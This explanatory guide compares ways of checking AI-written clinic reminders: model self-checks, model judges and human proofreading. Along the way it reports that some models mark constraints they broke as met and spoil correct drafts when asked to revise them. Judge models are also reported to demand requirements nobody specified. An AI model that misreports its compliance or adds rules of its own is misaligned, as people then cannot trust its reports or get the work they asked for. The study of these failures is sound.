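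The case for asking about each requirement separately is indirect but fairly strong. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 gained far more from the full method with a list than from criticism without one, but the models in Kruthof's study marked almost every constraint they had broken or stretched as met. It is safer to ask "Which words tell the patient to bring a medication list?" than "Does the reminder meet all ten requirements?", because the model has to quote the words instead of just saying the requirement is met. A program can then check that the quotation is in the reminder.

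Narrow questions can also catch what a general review misses. Song had Claude review the draft of the paper itself in a new conversation, and it found 15 errors. In another conversation focused on the references, Claude found that 7 of the 15 entries in the reference list had invented or incorrect author names.

The remaining risk is that the model changes a reminder that was already right. Suppose a share p of the reminders is faulty, and the self-check fixes a share f of those but spoils a share s of the correct ones. The check reduces the number of faulty reminders only if f × p is greater than s × (1 − p), which means:

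p > s / (s + f)

On Stav and colleagues' reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro fixed 25% of its wrong answers and spoiled 3.5% of its correct ones, so revision helps only if more than about 12% of the drafts are faulty. At the clinic's 5% error rate, it would fix about 12 reminders and spoil about 33. On the logical formulas, the same model spoiled none, so the check would help at any error rate. The clinic can't tell in advance which case is closer to its own.

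Asking the model for a list of faults instead of a new version can avoid most of the danger. If the model names a failed requirement and somebody confirms it, the model can fix that item and leave the rest alone. The program checks should then run again, because a sentence added about the medication list could push the reminder over 80 words.

Before relying on the check, the clinic should also try it on reminders known to be correct. In a word game that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

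## Asking a second model to judge the output

The clinic can also ask a different model to check each reminder. This second model, called a model judge, receives the request, the output and one or more requirements, and returns a verdict on each requirement, usually with a short reason. It also needs the source documents, as a self-check in a new conversation does.

A second model is a more useful judge than the model that produced the output because it may make different mistakes. The benefit probably doesn't come from judging somebody else's work. In Khullar and colleagues' study, telling the models that they had written the code made little difference to their ratings.

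### How well judges decide single requirements

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) tested 18 judges on long outputs from AI agents. Each of its 2,458 cases consists of one output, one requirement and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. The output is a research report in 1,615 cases (about 7,100 tokens on average) and the full record of a coding agent's work in the other 843 (49,400 tokens on average).

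The team took the requirements from earlier benchmarks and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Two groups of annotators then labeled every case independently, without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases, and the team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

Peng and colleagues score the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed requirements that the judge marks as failed and the share of met requirements that it marks as met. With a detection rate H and a false alarm rate F, this is ½(H + 1 − F), and guessing gives 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because agents met 83% of the coding requirements, so a judge that marked every one as met would score 83%.

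| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges did about as well as the annotators, even though the comparison slightly favors the annotators because the final labels were based on their verdicts. Judges did better on requirements about format than on those about reasoning. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% for format and 86.4% for logic.

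Even a judge that scores near 90% can reject many correct outputs, because false flags add up over a list of requirements. If it wrongly flagged each requirement 10% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about 65% of the clinic's fully correct reminders. However, an 80-word reminder should be much easier to judge than a coding record.

Judges' scores can be far lower on borderline cases. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a hard set built from requirements on which four model judges kept disagreeing. Balanced accuracy on this set was 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 72.3% for GPT-5.1, 83.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.8% for o3. o3's lead means little because it was one of the two models that supplied the reference verdicts. Human annotators agreed with only 85% of a sample of those verdicts, so some of the judges' apparent errors may not be errors. These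 scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary requirements, but borderline cases are probably more common among near misses.

### Accepting fragments and adding demands

Peng and colleagues read the leading judges' wrong verdicts and found two main types of failure. One is partial satisfaction, in which the judge accepts evidence for part of a requirement as proof of the whole. For example, one requirement was that a table row about a particular study give the study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed the row because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Another requirement limited a report to information from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the report because of its stated time frame and missed older evidence in the text.

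In requirement expansion, the judge applies a requirement that nobody specified. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that correctly described a filter for copied code because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

Some errors don't fit either type well. One requirement called for output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because it matched the language of the prompt. Peng and colleagues don't count how often each type occurs.

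At the clinic, a judge model might accept "keep taking your medication as usual" as a request for the medication list, which would be partial satisfaction. It might also reject a correct reminder for not explaining why the patient must fast, which would be requirement expansion.

How strict a judge is depends on the task. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted partial reasoning and near matches, while Claude was strict about facts and format. A judge's reputation as strict or lenient may therefore not hold for reminders, so the clinic needs to try it on them before choosing it.

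Telling the judge to be strict doesn't reliably help either. On a fifth of the cases, Peng and colleagues added an instruction to accept a requirement as met only if it was satisfied explicitly and completely. For coding records, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These figures are rough, because a fifth of the coding cases would include only about 30 failed requirements.

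The three leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, often made errors on different cases. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Peng and colleagues conclude that failures depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the requirement. But the overlap is still larger than chance would produce. If it means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with their error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%.

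*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, on judgments that people had also made. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent.

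The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's data consists of ratings on a scale, and the models tended to rate lower than people did. Peng and colleagues used yes-or-no requirements and removed the ambiguous ones. The clinic can expect judges to share more errors when they assess whether a reminder sounds friendly than when they check whether it includes the phone number.

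### Why judges miss what isn't there

Draft A's error is an omission, so a judge, like any other reviewer, has no wording to question. The judge can notice the omission only by checking the whole reminder against the requirement and finding no match.

Fu and colleagues found that models struggled to name lines missing from poems and code. They suggest this is because a model's attention finds information by matching against "keys" computed from each piece of the text, and missing text has no key. Letting models reason first raised their scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens, nearly three times the length of the average document.

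*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) argues that the difficulty of catching omissions isn't specific to language models. A reviewer can find an extra item by asking whether each item on the list belongs there. A missing item isn't on the list, so the reviewer has to think of it before asking whether it belongs. Even a reviewer who answered every such question correctly couldn't be sure the list was complete without knowing what else might belong on it.

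Chen and colleagues tested this with lists of words that fit a rule, such as containing a double letter. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, could see all 15 candidate words. It caught 94.3% of the wrongly included words but also proposed removing a word from 64.0% of the correct lists. It found 63.6% of the missing words and proposed adding one to 54.4% of the correct lists. Its detection rate was 30 percentage points above its false alarm rate for extra words but only 9 points above it for missing words, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance. Reasoning might help, since it nearly closed the gap between GPT-5.1's performance when judging words one at a time and when listing all the words that fit a rule.

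Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four judges worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked whether each answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and others contained a made-up supporting fact.

| Judge | Flagged intact solutions | Flagged solutions with a deleted step | Flagged solutions with an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
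| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Only the largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, treated invented facts differently from deleted steps. It flagged 29.3% of the solutions with invented facts and 4.7% of those with deleted steps. Its sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for invented facts and 0.4 for deleted steps.

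Madiraju points out that the judges had to say whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step, so passing a solution with a missing step is defensible when a reader can infer that step. All four models were also small by current standards, and the largest ran in a compressed form. The result is still a useful warning about how to phrase the question. Draft A does make sense, so a judge asked whether it makes sense should say yes.

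The clearest evidence comes from documents much like the clinic's. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on pairs of nearly identical notes on medical consultations. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single fault. The fault was a removed fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The judge rated each note separately against the transcript of the consultation. Its score was how often it gave the faulty note the lower rating, with ties counted as half, so a coin flip would score 0.50.

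Eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT model without extended reasoning, scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on removed facts. A Gemini model showed the same gap with two of the prompts.

Telling the judge to look for missing information didn't solve the problem. When the judge gave a single yes-or-no verdict, the instruction raised the detection rate for omissions from 9.6% to 40.3%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 8.9% to 31.8%. The judge's d′ was still only about 0.2, so the instruction mainly made it more willing to flag notes.

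A judge asked to pick the better of two drafts may prefer one even when both are equally good. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found this tendency in models that evaluate answers about images, and found that rating one answer at a time was more stable. A judge's preference for one draft is therefore weak evidence that the other has a fault.

Newer judges can also overlook omissions if they aren't asked about completeness. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude 5.5 models judge security reports about simulated computer systems, giving them a full inventory of each system. When asked for an overall verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 12 reports that lacked a required finding, Haiku 5.5 passed 10 and Opus 5.5 passed nine. When given six hand-written yes-or-no questions per system, Sonnet caught every faulty report and still passed 96% of the correct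 ones.

### One overall verdict or one per requirement

Separate questions might help only because they tell the judge what to look for. Fox and colleagues tested this on 131 of their pairs with omissions, using a model to list the facts in each transcript:

| What the judge did | Score on omissions |
|---|---|
| Gave the note one overall rating | 0.57 |
| Gave one rating with the list of facts in view | 0.63 |
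| Gave one rating after extended reasoning | 0.67 |
| Gave one rating with both the list and extended reasoning | 0.70 |
| Marked each fact on a similar list as present or absent | 0.79 |

The list accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.79, and the separate verdicts for the rest.

The separate verdicts are useful only if nobody averages them. A typical list had about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changed the share that the note covered. When the team flagged notes whose share fell below a cutoff, it caught 7.6% of the faulty notes. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact raised that to 20.6%, with the same false alarm rate of 2.1%.

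Across all the pairs, this rule caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with extended reasoning, which told the model to list the facts and then check them, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. Both methods have a d′ of about 1.2, so the single prompt seems to flag notes more readily but not to distinguish incomplete notes from complete ones any better. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much ($0.046 per note against $0.45), but it returned only a rating, while the other method identified the missing fact.

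Neither method is good enough to rely on alone. If 50 of 1,000 reminders were faulty, a judge that matched the single prompt's rates would catch 18 of them and raise about 59 false alarms. Both methods were also much worse at catching omissions when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. The clinic should get better results because it already has a list of ten requirements, so a model doesn't need to work out dozens of facts from a conversation.

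Separate questions can also lead a judge to reject correct outputs if they cover the wrong things. When a model wrote the questions for Asgari and colleagues' security reports, Sonnet passed only 4% of the correct reports. Many of the questions were about content that the task didn't require, such as advice on fixing a weakness. This is requirement expansion again, but it comes from the questions, so a better judge won't prevent it. Changing the judge altered the pass rate by only a few points.

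General questions can be too strict as well. On a set of AI answers that people had checked against source passages, a judge model giving an overall verdict passed 80.6% of the faithful answers and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general questions about faithfulness, it passed 41.2% and caught 95.0%, so d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.4. One of the questions allowed no conclusions beyond what the source directly supports. About half of the faithful answers to users' questions failed it because they had to combine several passages.

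Asgari and colleagues offer a simple way to find such questions. If an output fails m questions, they assign each one 1/m of the responsibility. They prove that this share equals the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors. If the judge wrongly fails a correct reminder on questions 7 and 10, each question's share is half. The clinic can add up the shares over a batch of correct reminders and reword the questions with the highest totals.

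With one set of model-written questions, allowing one failed question per output raised the share of correct security reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. But this rule would also pass drafts A, B and C even when the judge correctly found the one fault in each.

Whether to ask the questions in separate calls depends on the length of the output. On coding records, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested scored lower with four or five requirements in one call, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes in score ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Pan and colleagues also found that judges did better with one requirement at a time than with a full checklist, but Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions either way. For an 80-word reminder, it is reasonable to start with one call that returns ten separate verdicts.

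Asking a judge the same question several times helps only if its errors are occasional. If a judge is right about a requirement 80% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts is right about 90% of the time, but if accuracy starts at 30%, it falls to about 22%. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the gain came from the first three to five verdicts, and on coding records GPT-OSS-120B did worse with nine verdicts than with one.

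### A judge's question for draft A

If the clinic lets the reminder ask for the medication list in any wording, its question for the judge could be:

> The reminder must tell the patient, in any wording, to bring a list of their medications. This requirement comes from the preparation sheet. Search the whole reminder and copy the exact words that meet the requirement, or write "absent" if there are none. An instruction about taking medication does not count. Do not demand anything that the requirement does not state. Then answer "met" or "not met".

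For draft A, the correct answer is "absent" and "not met".

The option to write "absent" matters because a question such as "Which words tell the patient to bring a medication list?" implies that the words exist. Madiraju found that models often accept an unsupported premise in a question if they can use it. In one word problem that gave no prices, a model answered that the total in dollars could not be determined. When the question included an invented price of $3 each, it answered $42. A judge asked for missing words might similarly quote the closest sentence about medication.

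As with a self-check, a program can confirm that the words the judge quotes are in the reminder, and a person can quickly see whether they are enough to meet the requirement. For example, "keep taking your medication as usual" clearly meets only part of it.

When the judge returns a "not met" verdict, it has no words from the reminder to quote, but it can quote the line in the preparation sheet that creates the requirement. Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact method similarly backs each flag with a quotation from the transcript. If the judge can't find such a line, it may have invented the requirement.

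The judge can quote words that break the ban on mentioning the diagnosis, but it has nothing to quote when a reminder complies. The clinic therefore needs to decide what counts as evidence for each item. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) does this by giving every checklist item a type of evidence and a rule for using it. None of these studies isolates the effect of quoting, and a genuine quotation can still mislead, just as a reminder that says to ignore the fasting rule can pass a keyword search.

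The clinic can test whether the judge is applying a requirement by reversing it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with criteria for medical conversations. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma's responses and 32.2% of cases with LLaMA's. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a response can fail both a criterion and its apparent opposite. For example, a reply that never mentions a doctor neither recommends seeing one nor advises against it. The clinic should use an exact negation, such as "The reminder must not tell the patient to bring a list of their medications". Draft A meets that requirement, so a judge that still answers "not met" isn't applying it.

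Questions based on the list won't catch an invented instruction, such as "stop taking your tablets the day before", unless an item rules it out. Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact method scored only 0.66 on added or altered facts, compared with 0.98 for their single prompt that returned one overall rating. The clinic should therefore also have the judge check each sentence of the reminder and quote the source that supports each statement.

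## Having a person read the output

A member of the clinic's staff who reads the reminder can still catch errors that the programs and model judges missed. But even good readers can overlook errors, because some of the habits that help people read quickly also hide mistakes from them.

### How skilled reading hides errors

Huang and Staub (2021) demonstrate the problem in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* with the opening paragraph of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. They added a second "the", removed a "to" and swapped two neighboring words. They expect many skilled readers to miss at least one of the three changes.

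Decades of eye-tracking have shown that skilled readers look directly at most words. When a word doesn't fit, they usually slow down or look back almost at once. They skip some predictable words, but only after seeing enough of the word at the edge of their vision to confirm it. Huang and Staub therefore reject an old explanation of why readers miss errors, which is that they guess most words from context and look at the page only closely enough to confirm the guess.

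Huang and Staub give more credit to the idea that readers correct the text as they go. On this account, a reader treats the words on the page as a possibly damaged copy of what the writer meant, and works out the likeliest message:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

The first factor on the right is how likely anybody is to mean that message. The second is how likely the message is to end up as the words on the page, through a slip by the writer or the reader. Suppose a reminder says "Do eat in the 8 hours before your appointment". Clinics often tell patients not to eat, and dropping a word is a common slip, so both factors are high for "Do not eat". A hurried reader may understand the reminder that way and never notice that "not" is missing.

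Experiments support both parts of the formula. Readers tend to supply the missing "to" in "The mother gave the candle the daughter", but they seldom ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", because people drop words more often than they add them. Readers also make fewer such corrections when many of the surrounding sentences are implausible.

Readers seem to correct these errors without knowing it. In Huang and Staub's own studies, when people missed an error, their eye movements generally showed no sign that they had registered it. So a reviewer can't count on a vague feeling that something is wrong. People overlook these errors even in single sentences they are checking for mistakes, so daydreaming doesn't fully explain the misses.

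Short grammatical words are especially easy to miss. The Psychonomic Society's *Seeing not just any evil* describes a classic test in which people count a letter, such as "e", in a short text. Their counts are closer to the number in the content words than to the number in the whole text, perhaps because readers often skip words like "the". The words "not" and "before" in a reminder are just as short, and what the patient does depends on them.

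### Misspellings, missing words and wrong meanings

How many errors people find depends heavily on the kind of error. For Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, students read a 14-page biography of Al Gore that contained 40 misspellings, 10 missing words and 10 repeated words. Three groups received different instructions:

| Instructions | Misspellings found | Missing words found | Repeated words found |
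|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and understand the text | 83% | 52% | 48% |
| Find errors | 84% | 57% | 54% |
| Understand the text, and circle any errors you notice | 71% | 34% | 31% |

The last row probably overstates how much people notice in ordinary reading, because Harris and Perfetti excluded the 14 students, out of 63 in that group, who circled nothing.

Students missed more misspellings in predictable words. When reading for both errors and content, they found about 80% of the misspellings in words that were easy to guess from context and 86% of those in words that were hard to guess. The difference is modest, but it makes errors harder to catch in standard messages, where nearly every word is predictable.

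Errors of meaning are even harder to catch. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 adults passages of about 350 words with equal numbers of spelling, grammar and meaning errors. In one meaning error, the words "smokers" and "nonsmokers" were swapped. The adults had seven minutes for each passage, but they found and corrected only 39% of the meaning errors, compared with 76% of the spelling errors and 63% of the grammar errors.

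People struggled mostly with finding the errors. They corrected 83% of all errors when bold italics marked the locations, and 59% when nothing was marked. The marking helped most with errors of meaning.

A reader can tell almost automatically that "graeter" is wrong from the word alone. To see that "never" should be "always", the reader has to relate it to the rest of the sentence and perhaps to earlier ones, which takes attention. This fits earlier studies that Shafto reviews, in which noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on context but didn't affect how well they found misspellings. A quiet room may therefore matter more for checking a reminder's instructions than for checking its spelling. Shafto's older participants, aged 64 to 79, did as well as the younger ones on spelling but found fewer errors of grammar and meaning.

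Misspellings can be harder to notice than some grammar errors. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* (Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen, 2023), 211 Danish high school students underlined errors while reading for content. They found 71% of the word-order errors but only 33% of the misspellings, most of which sounded like the correct word. They also found more of the wrong verb forms that sounded different from the right ones (68%) than of those that sounded the same (50%). Søby and colleagues didn't design the study to compare spelling with grammar directly, so the gap between 71% and 33% is only suggestive.

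Rates for misspellings are a poor guide to checking a language model's work, because models rarely misspell words. Shafto's 39% for errors of meaning seems closer to what a reviewer of AI output will achieve, though even that may be too high. The errors in Shafto's passages contradicted the surrounding text or common knowledge, whereas "no food for 6 hours" in draft C contradicts only a preparation sheet that the reader may not have open.

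Harris and Perfetti's study of missing words has a similar limitation. A missing word usually breaks the sentence, and students who were looking for errors still overlooked almost half of the missing words. Draft A leaves out the medication list but has no broken sentences.

### Whether people miss more in their own writing

Many writers believe they overlook errors in their own text that they would see in somebody else's, and an older experiment supported them. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, each proofread either that essay or another student's. They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones.

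Students found more errors in someone else's essay if they had first read an error-free copy of it, so familiarity alone wasn't the problem. A second experiment, in which students waited two weeks before proofreading, suggested that people miss errors in their own text because they are extremely familiar with it, and that having written it matters little. Each group had only about ten people, so these results could easily fail to hold up.

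Two later experiments, which also tracked readers' eye movements, mostly failed to confirm the effect. Each essay contained 20 planted errors, and readers found about 83% to 89% of them. They found wrong words less often than misspellings, and errors in short grammatical words less often than errors in content words. In one experiment, people tended to do slightly better on their own essays. In the other, writers studied their essays beforehand to become overfamiliar with them and did slightly worse on them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

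Studies of familiar text in general also contradict each other. Harris and Perfetti describe some in which reading a passage beforehand made proofreading faster and more accurate, and another in which familiarity made people miss more errors.

The evidence that writers overlook their own errors is too weak to support a comparison with language models, some of which tend to leave errors in their own answers uncorrected. The tests on models therefore have to be judged separately.

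The clinic therefore has no strong reason to stop the person who wrote the request from checking the reminder, but it has some reason to be wary of a checker who has just spent an hour on the same template.

### Missing the second error

Finding one error can make people less likely to find another. Radiologists have known this effect as "satisfaction of search" for more than 50 years. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence that radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss the next.

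The same thing seems to happen in proofreading. In *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors* (Gloskey, 2018), people looked for misspelled words among correctly spelled ones. After finding an easy misspelling, they searched less thoroughly and were less likely to find a difficult one. It made no difference whether the words were in a line or scattered at random.

The effect may occur because people are satisfied with their first find and search less carefully, or because that find uses up attention or memory they need for the rest of the search. Gloskey's results support the first explanation. So do other eye-tracking results from the same kind of task, in which people responded faster and looked more briefly at the second misspelling after finding the first. If this explanation is right, a rule that makes people finish the search should help more than a rest would.

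The effect may be smaller than it looks. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, show that the usual way of calculating how often people find a second target is biased. To see how such a bias can arise, suppose a reader finds any given error 60% of the time, whether or not they find another. Among drafts with two errors, the reader finds both in 36% and only one in 48%. In the 84% of drafts where the reader finds at least one error, they therefore find the other only 43% of the time (36/84). Comparing this 43% with the 60% for drafts with a single error would wrongly suggest that finding one error makes a reader much more likely to miss another.

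The risk for the clinic is that a reader will catch an obvious minor fault and miss a serious one that is harder to see. A reader who spots "14 December 2026" where the messaging guide requires "2026-12-14" may send the reminder back with a note about the date, without noticing that the 6-hour fast is also wrong.

### Inspecting spreadsheets

Checking a finished spreadsheet is probably the closest older equivalent of checking a language model's output. A spreadsheet can look neat and show a value for every total even when the formulas behind it are wrong. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, the same rate as for the clinic's imagined reviewer in the first section.

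The average detection rate hides wide differences between errors. In one study that Panko reviews, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Three had detection rates below 10%, and half had rates below 40%. More than 40% of the developers missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14.

Panko doesn't give a separate detection rate for omissions but says it is very low, especially when the omission comes from misreading the situation. That makes sense, because an inspector who misreads the situation in the same way will think the spreadsheet is complete. Omissions are also common. They made up 31% of the errors people made while building a spreadsheet in one experiment and 53% in another. In the second, most of the omissions came from forgetting to multiply by the number of workers, days or hours. Panko thinks the 53% is unusually high because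 the task packed all three numbers into two short sentences.

Counting omissions as errors can raise the measured error rate considerably. In one experiment, 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors when omissions were ignored, and 63% when they were included.

In a study that Panko cites, more experienced spreadsheet users inspected faster than less experienced ones but found no more errors. Panko also argues that people overrate their own checking because they remember the errors they fixed and never learn how many they missed. A staff member who has corrected dozens of reminders may believe that few faulty ones get past, and the work itself gives them no way to find out otherwise. Panko recommends far more testing, including inspection by teams.

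### People reading explanations written by AI

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025; revised since it was first posted) provides the most direct evidence on how people read a model's work. The researchers asked 800 people on Amazon's crowdworking platform to judge one explanation each. Each explanation gave step-by-step reasoning on a moral question about an image and a short description of a situation, then ended with a verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable.

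GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the original explanations. A second model and human annotators confirmed that they were sound. The team then left some as they were and put a single error into each of the others:

- For an omission, the team deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed the text around the gap.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
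- For an invention, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

Each person answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" and then rated agreement with the verdict and trust in the system from 1 to 7. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the flag rates:

| Explanation | Flagged as containing an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust in system | d′ |
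|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 1.4 |

People missed about six in ten omissions and about three in ten of the other errors. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so they probably caught some of the 39.4% of omissions by luck. Each person judged only one explanation, so the d′ values describe the group, not individual readers.

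People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a sound explanation (3.12 against 3.23), while those who flagged the error rated their trust at 1.99. The worst outcome is a reader who misses the error and also strongly agrees with the verdict or trusts the system. This happened with 27.5% of the omissions, 14.5% of the contradictions and 13.0% of the inventions. The paper's appendix gives 42% and 35% for omissions, depending on the verdict, which can't be reconciled with 27.5%, but omissions are worst on both sets of figures.

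Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have noticed the missing step but thought it too obvious to mention. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because a person who sees that an explanation skips a step could reasonably answer that it contains no "factual or logical error". The clinic's case is clearer, because a missing medication list breaks a written requirement whether or not the patient could guess the medications.

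### The effect of the verdict and the tone

Readers were much readier to find fault when the verdict was wrong, as judged by the labels in the set of moral questions that the team used:

| Explanation | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% |

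Readers flagged sound explanations 23 points more often when the verdict was wrong, about the same increase as for faulty ones. Apparently, disliking the conclusion mostly made readers more willing to call the reasoning wrong, not better at seeing it clearly. The overall message of a near miss is usually right, so readers tend to judge it more leniently.

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some and "clearly" and "definitely" in others. People flagged 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The drop in flagging seemed largest for omissions. Agreement and trust barely changed.

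Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone reduces scrutiny. That is plausible, but the three percentages seem to include the sound explanations, since the average for faulty ones alone would be about 58%. A confident tone may therefore reduce false alarms as well as correct flags, which would mean it makes readers more reluctant to object but not necessarily worse at spotting errors. Either way, more faulty text gets through. A reader who knows this can at least ignore words like "clearly".

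### Giving models the same task

The team put the same question to six models that can process images. The models found 30% to 68% of the omissions, 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the inventions. Like the people, they had the most trouble finding omissions.

Repeating the question helped little. In a smaller test with five attempts per explanation, the model identified contradictions in 100% of the attempts, inventions in 95.6% and omissions in 28.4%. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts, so no way of combining the five answers could have caught them.

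Changing the question helped a great deal:

| Question to the model | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Inventions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general question that people answered | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| A question that defines the three types of error | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| A question aimed at missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the types of error more than doubled the detection of omissions without adding false alarms, raising d′ for omissions from about 0.3 to 1.6. Asking specifically about omissions caught a few more of them but also flagged half of the sound explanations, which lowered d′ to about 1.3, and it caught fewer errors of the other two types. A checker looking for one kind of fault evidently starts to see it where it isn't and pays less attention to other kinds.

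The definitions probably had an unfair advantage, because the team had already used a model with the same list of error types to screen the explanations. Telling a judge to look for missing information helped much less with the medical notes in the previous section. Defining what counts as an omission may be more useful, but two experiments on different material aren't enough to show that.

Nobody has yet tried the improved question on people in this experiment. The test would be easy, and the result for models gives some reason to think the question would help people too. That result also suggests that the 39.4% partly reflects the question asked and isn't a fixed limit on what human readers can find.

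Omissions were also the most common error in explanations that the six models wrote unaided, but the paper's figures for their frequency are hard to reconcile. One analysis finds omissions in 56% to 68% of the explanations, while another finds errors of any type in only 19% to 26% of GPT-5.2's explanations.

### A reading routine for the clinic

Because different errors call for different kinds of attention, it makes sense to read for them separately. For the clinic's reminders, a staff member with the requirement list and the source documents at hand could make four short passes:

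1. **Requirements.** Go down the list and underline the words in the reminder that meet each item. If there are none, write "absent". This pass catches draft A.
2. **Values.** Compare every date, time, number and name with the booking record or the preparation sheet. This catches the 6-hour fast in draft C and the date notation in draft B.
3. **Additions.** Go through the reminder sentence by sentence and name the document that supports each statement. This catches an invented instruction or a mention of the diagnosis.
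4. **Sense.** Read the whole reminder aloud as if you were the patient. This may catch a dropped "not" or two instructions that contradict each other.

The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) recommends reading aloud, citing an experiment in which it improved proofreading but an unusual font meant to slow readers down did not. Reading aloud will probably help least with errors that sound right, such as the Danish misspellings.

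No experiment in this section tested the four passes as a routine. The argument for them is that each pass has the reader make a specific comparison instead of searching for anything wrong. The omission-only question produced false alarms, which is a reason to keep the requirements pass strict. If an item isn't on the list, the reader can suggest adding it but shouldn't fail the reminder for lacking it.

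The reader should also do this pass before judging the message as a whole. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people were slower to object when the conclusion was right, and a reader who has already decided that a reminder looks fine will probably be slower to object too.

After finding a fault, the reader should write it down and carry on to the end of the list. A form with a box for every requirement makes it harder to stop early than one with a single box marked "approved" or "rejected". Finishing the list matters even more for long outputs, where one fault usually means there are others, as on CL-Bench. Once the faults are corrected, the affected passes need repeating.

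At two minutes each, 1,000 reminders would take a person about 33 hours to review. Program checks would leave more of that time for the items that need judgment. The clinic could also reserve the full routine for reminders with preparation instructions, where a missed error does the most harm.

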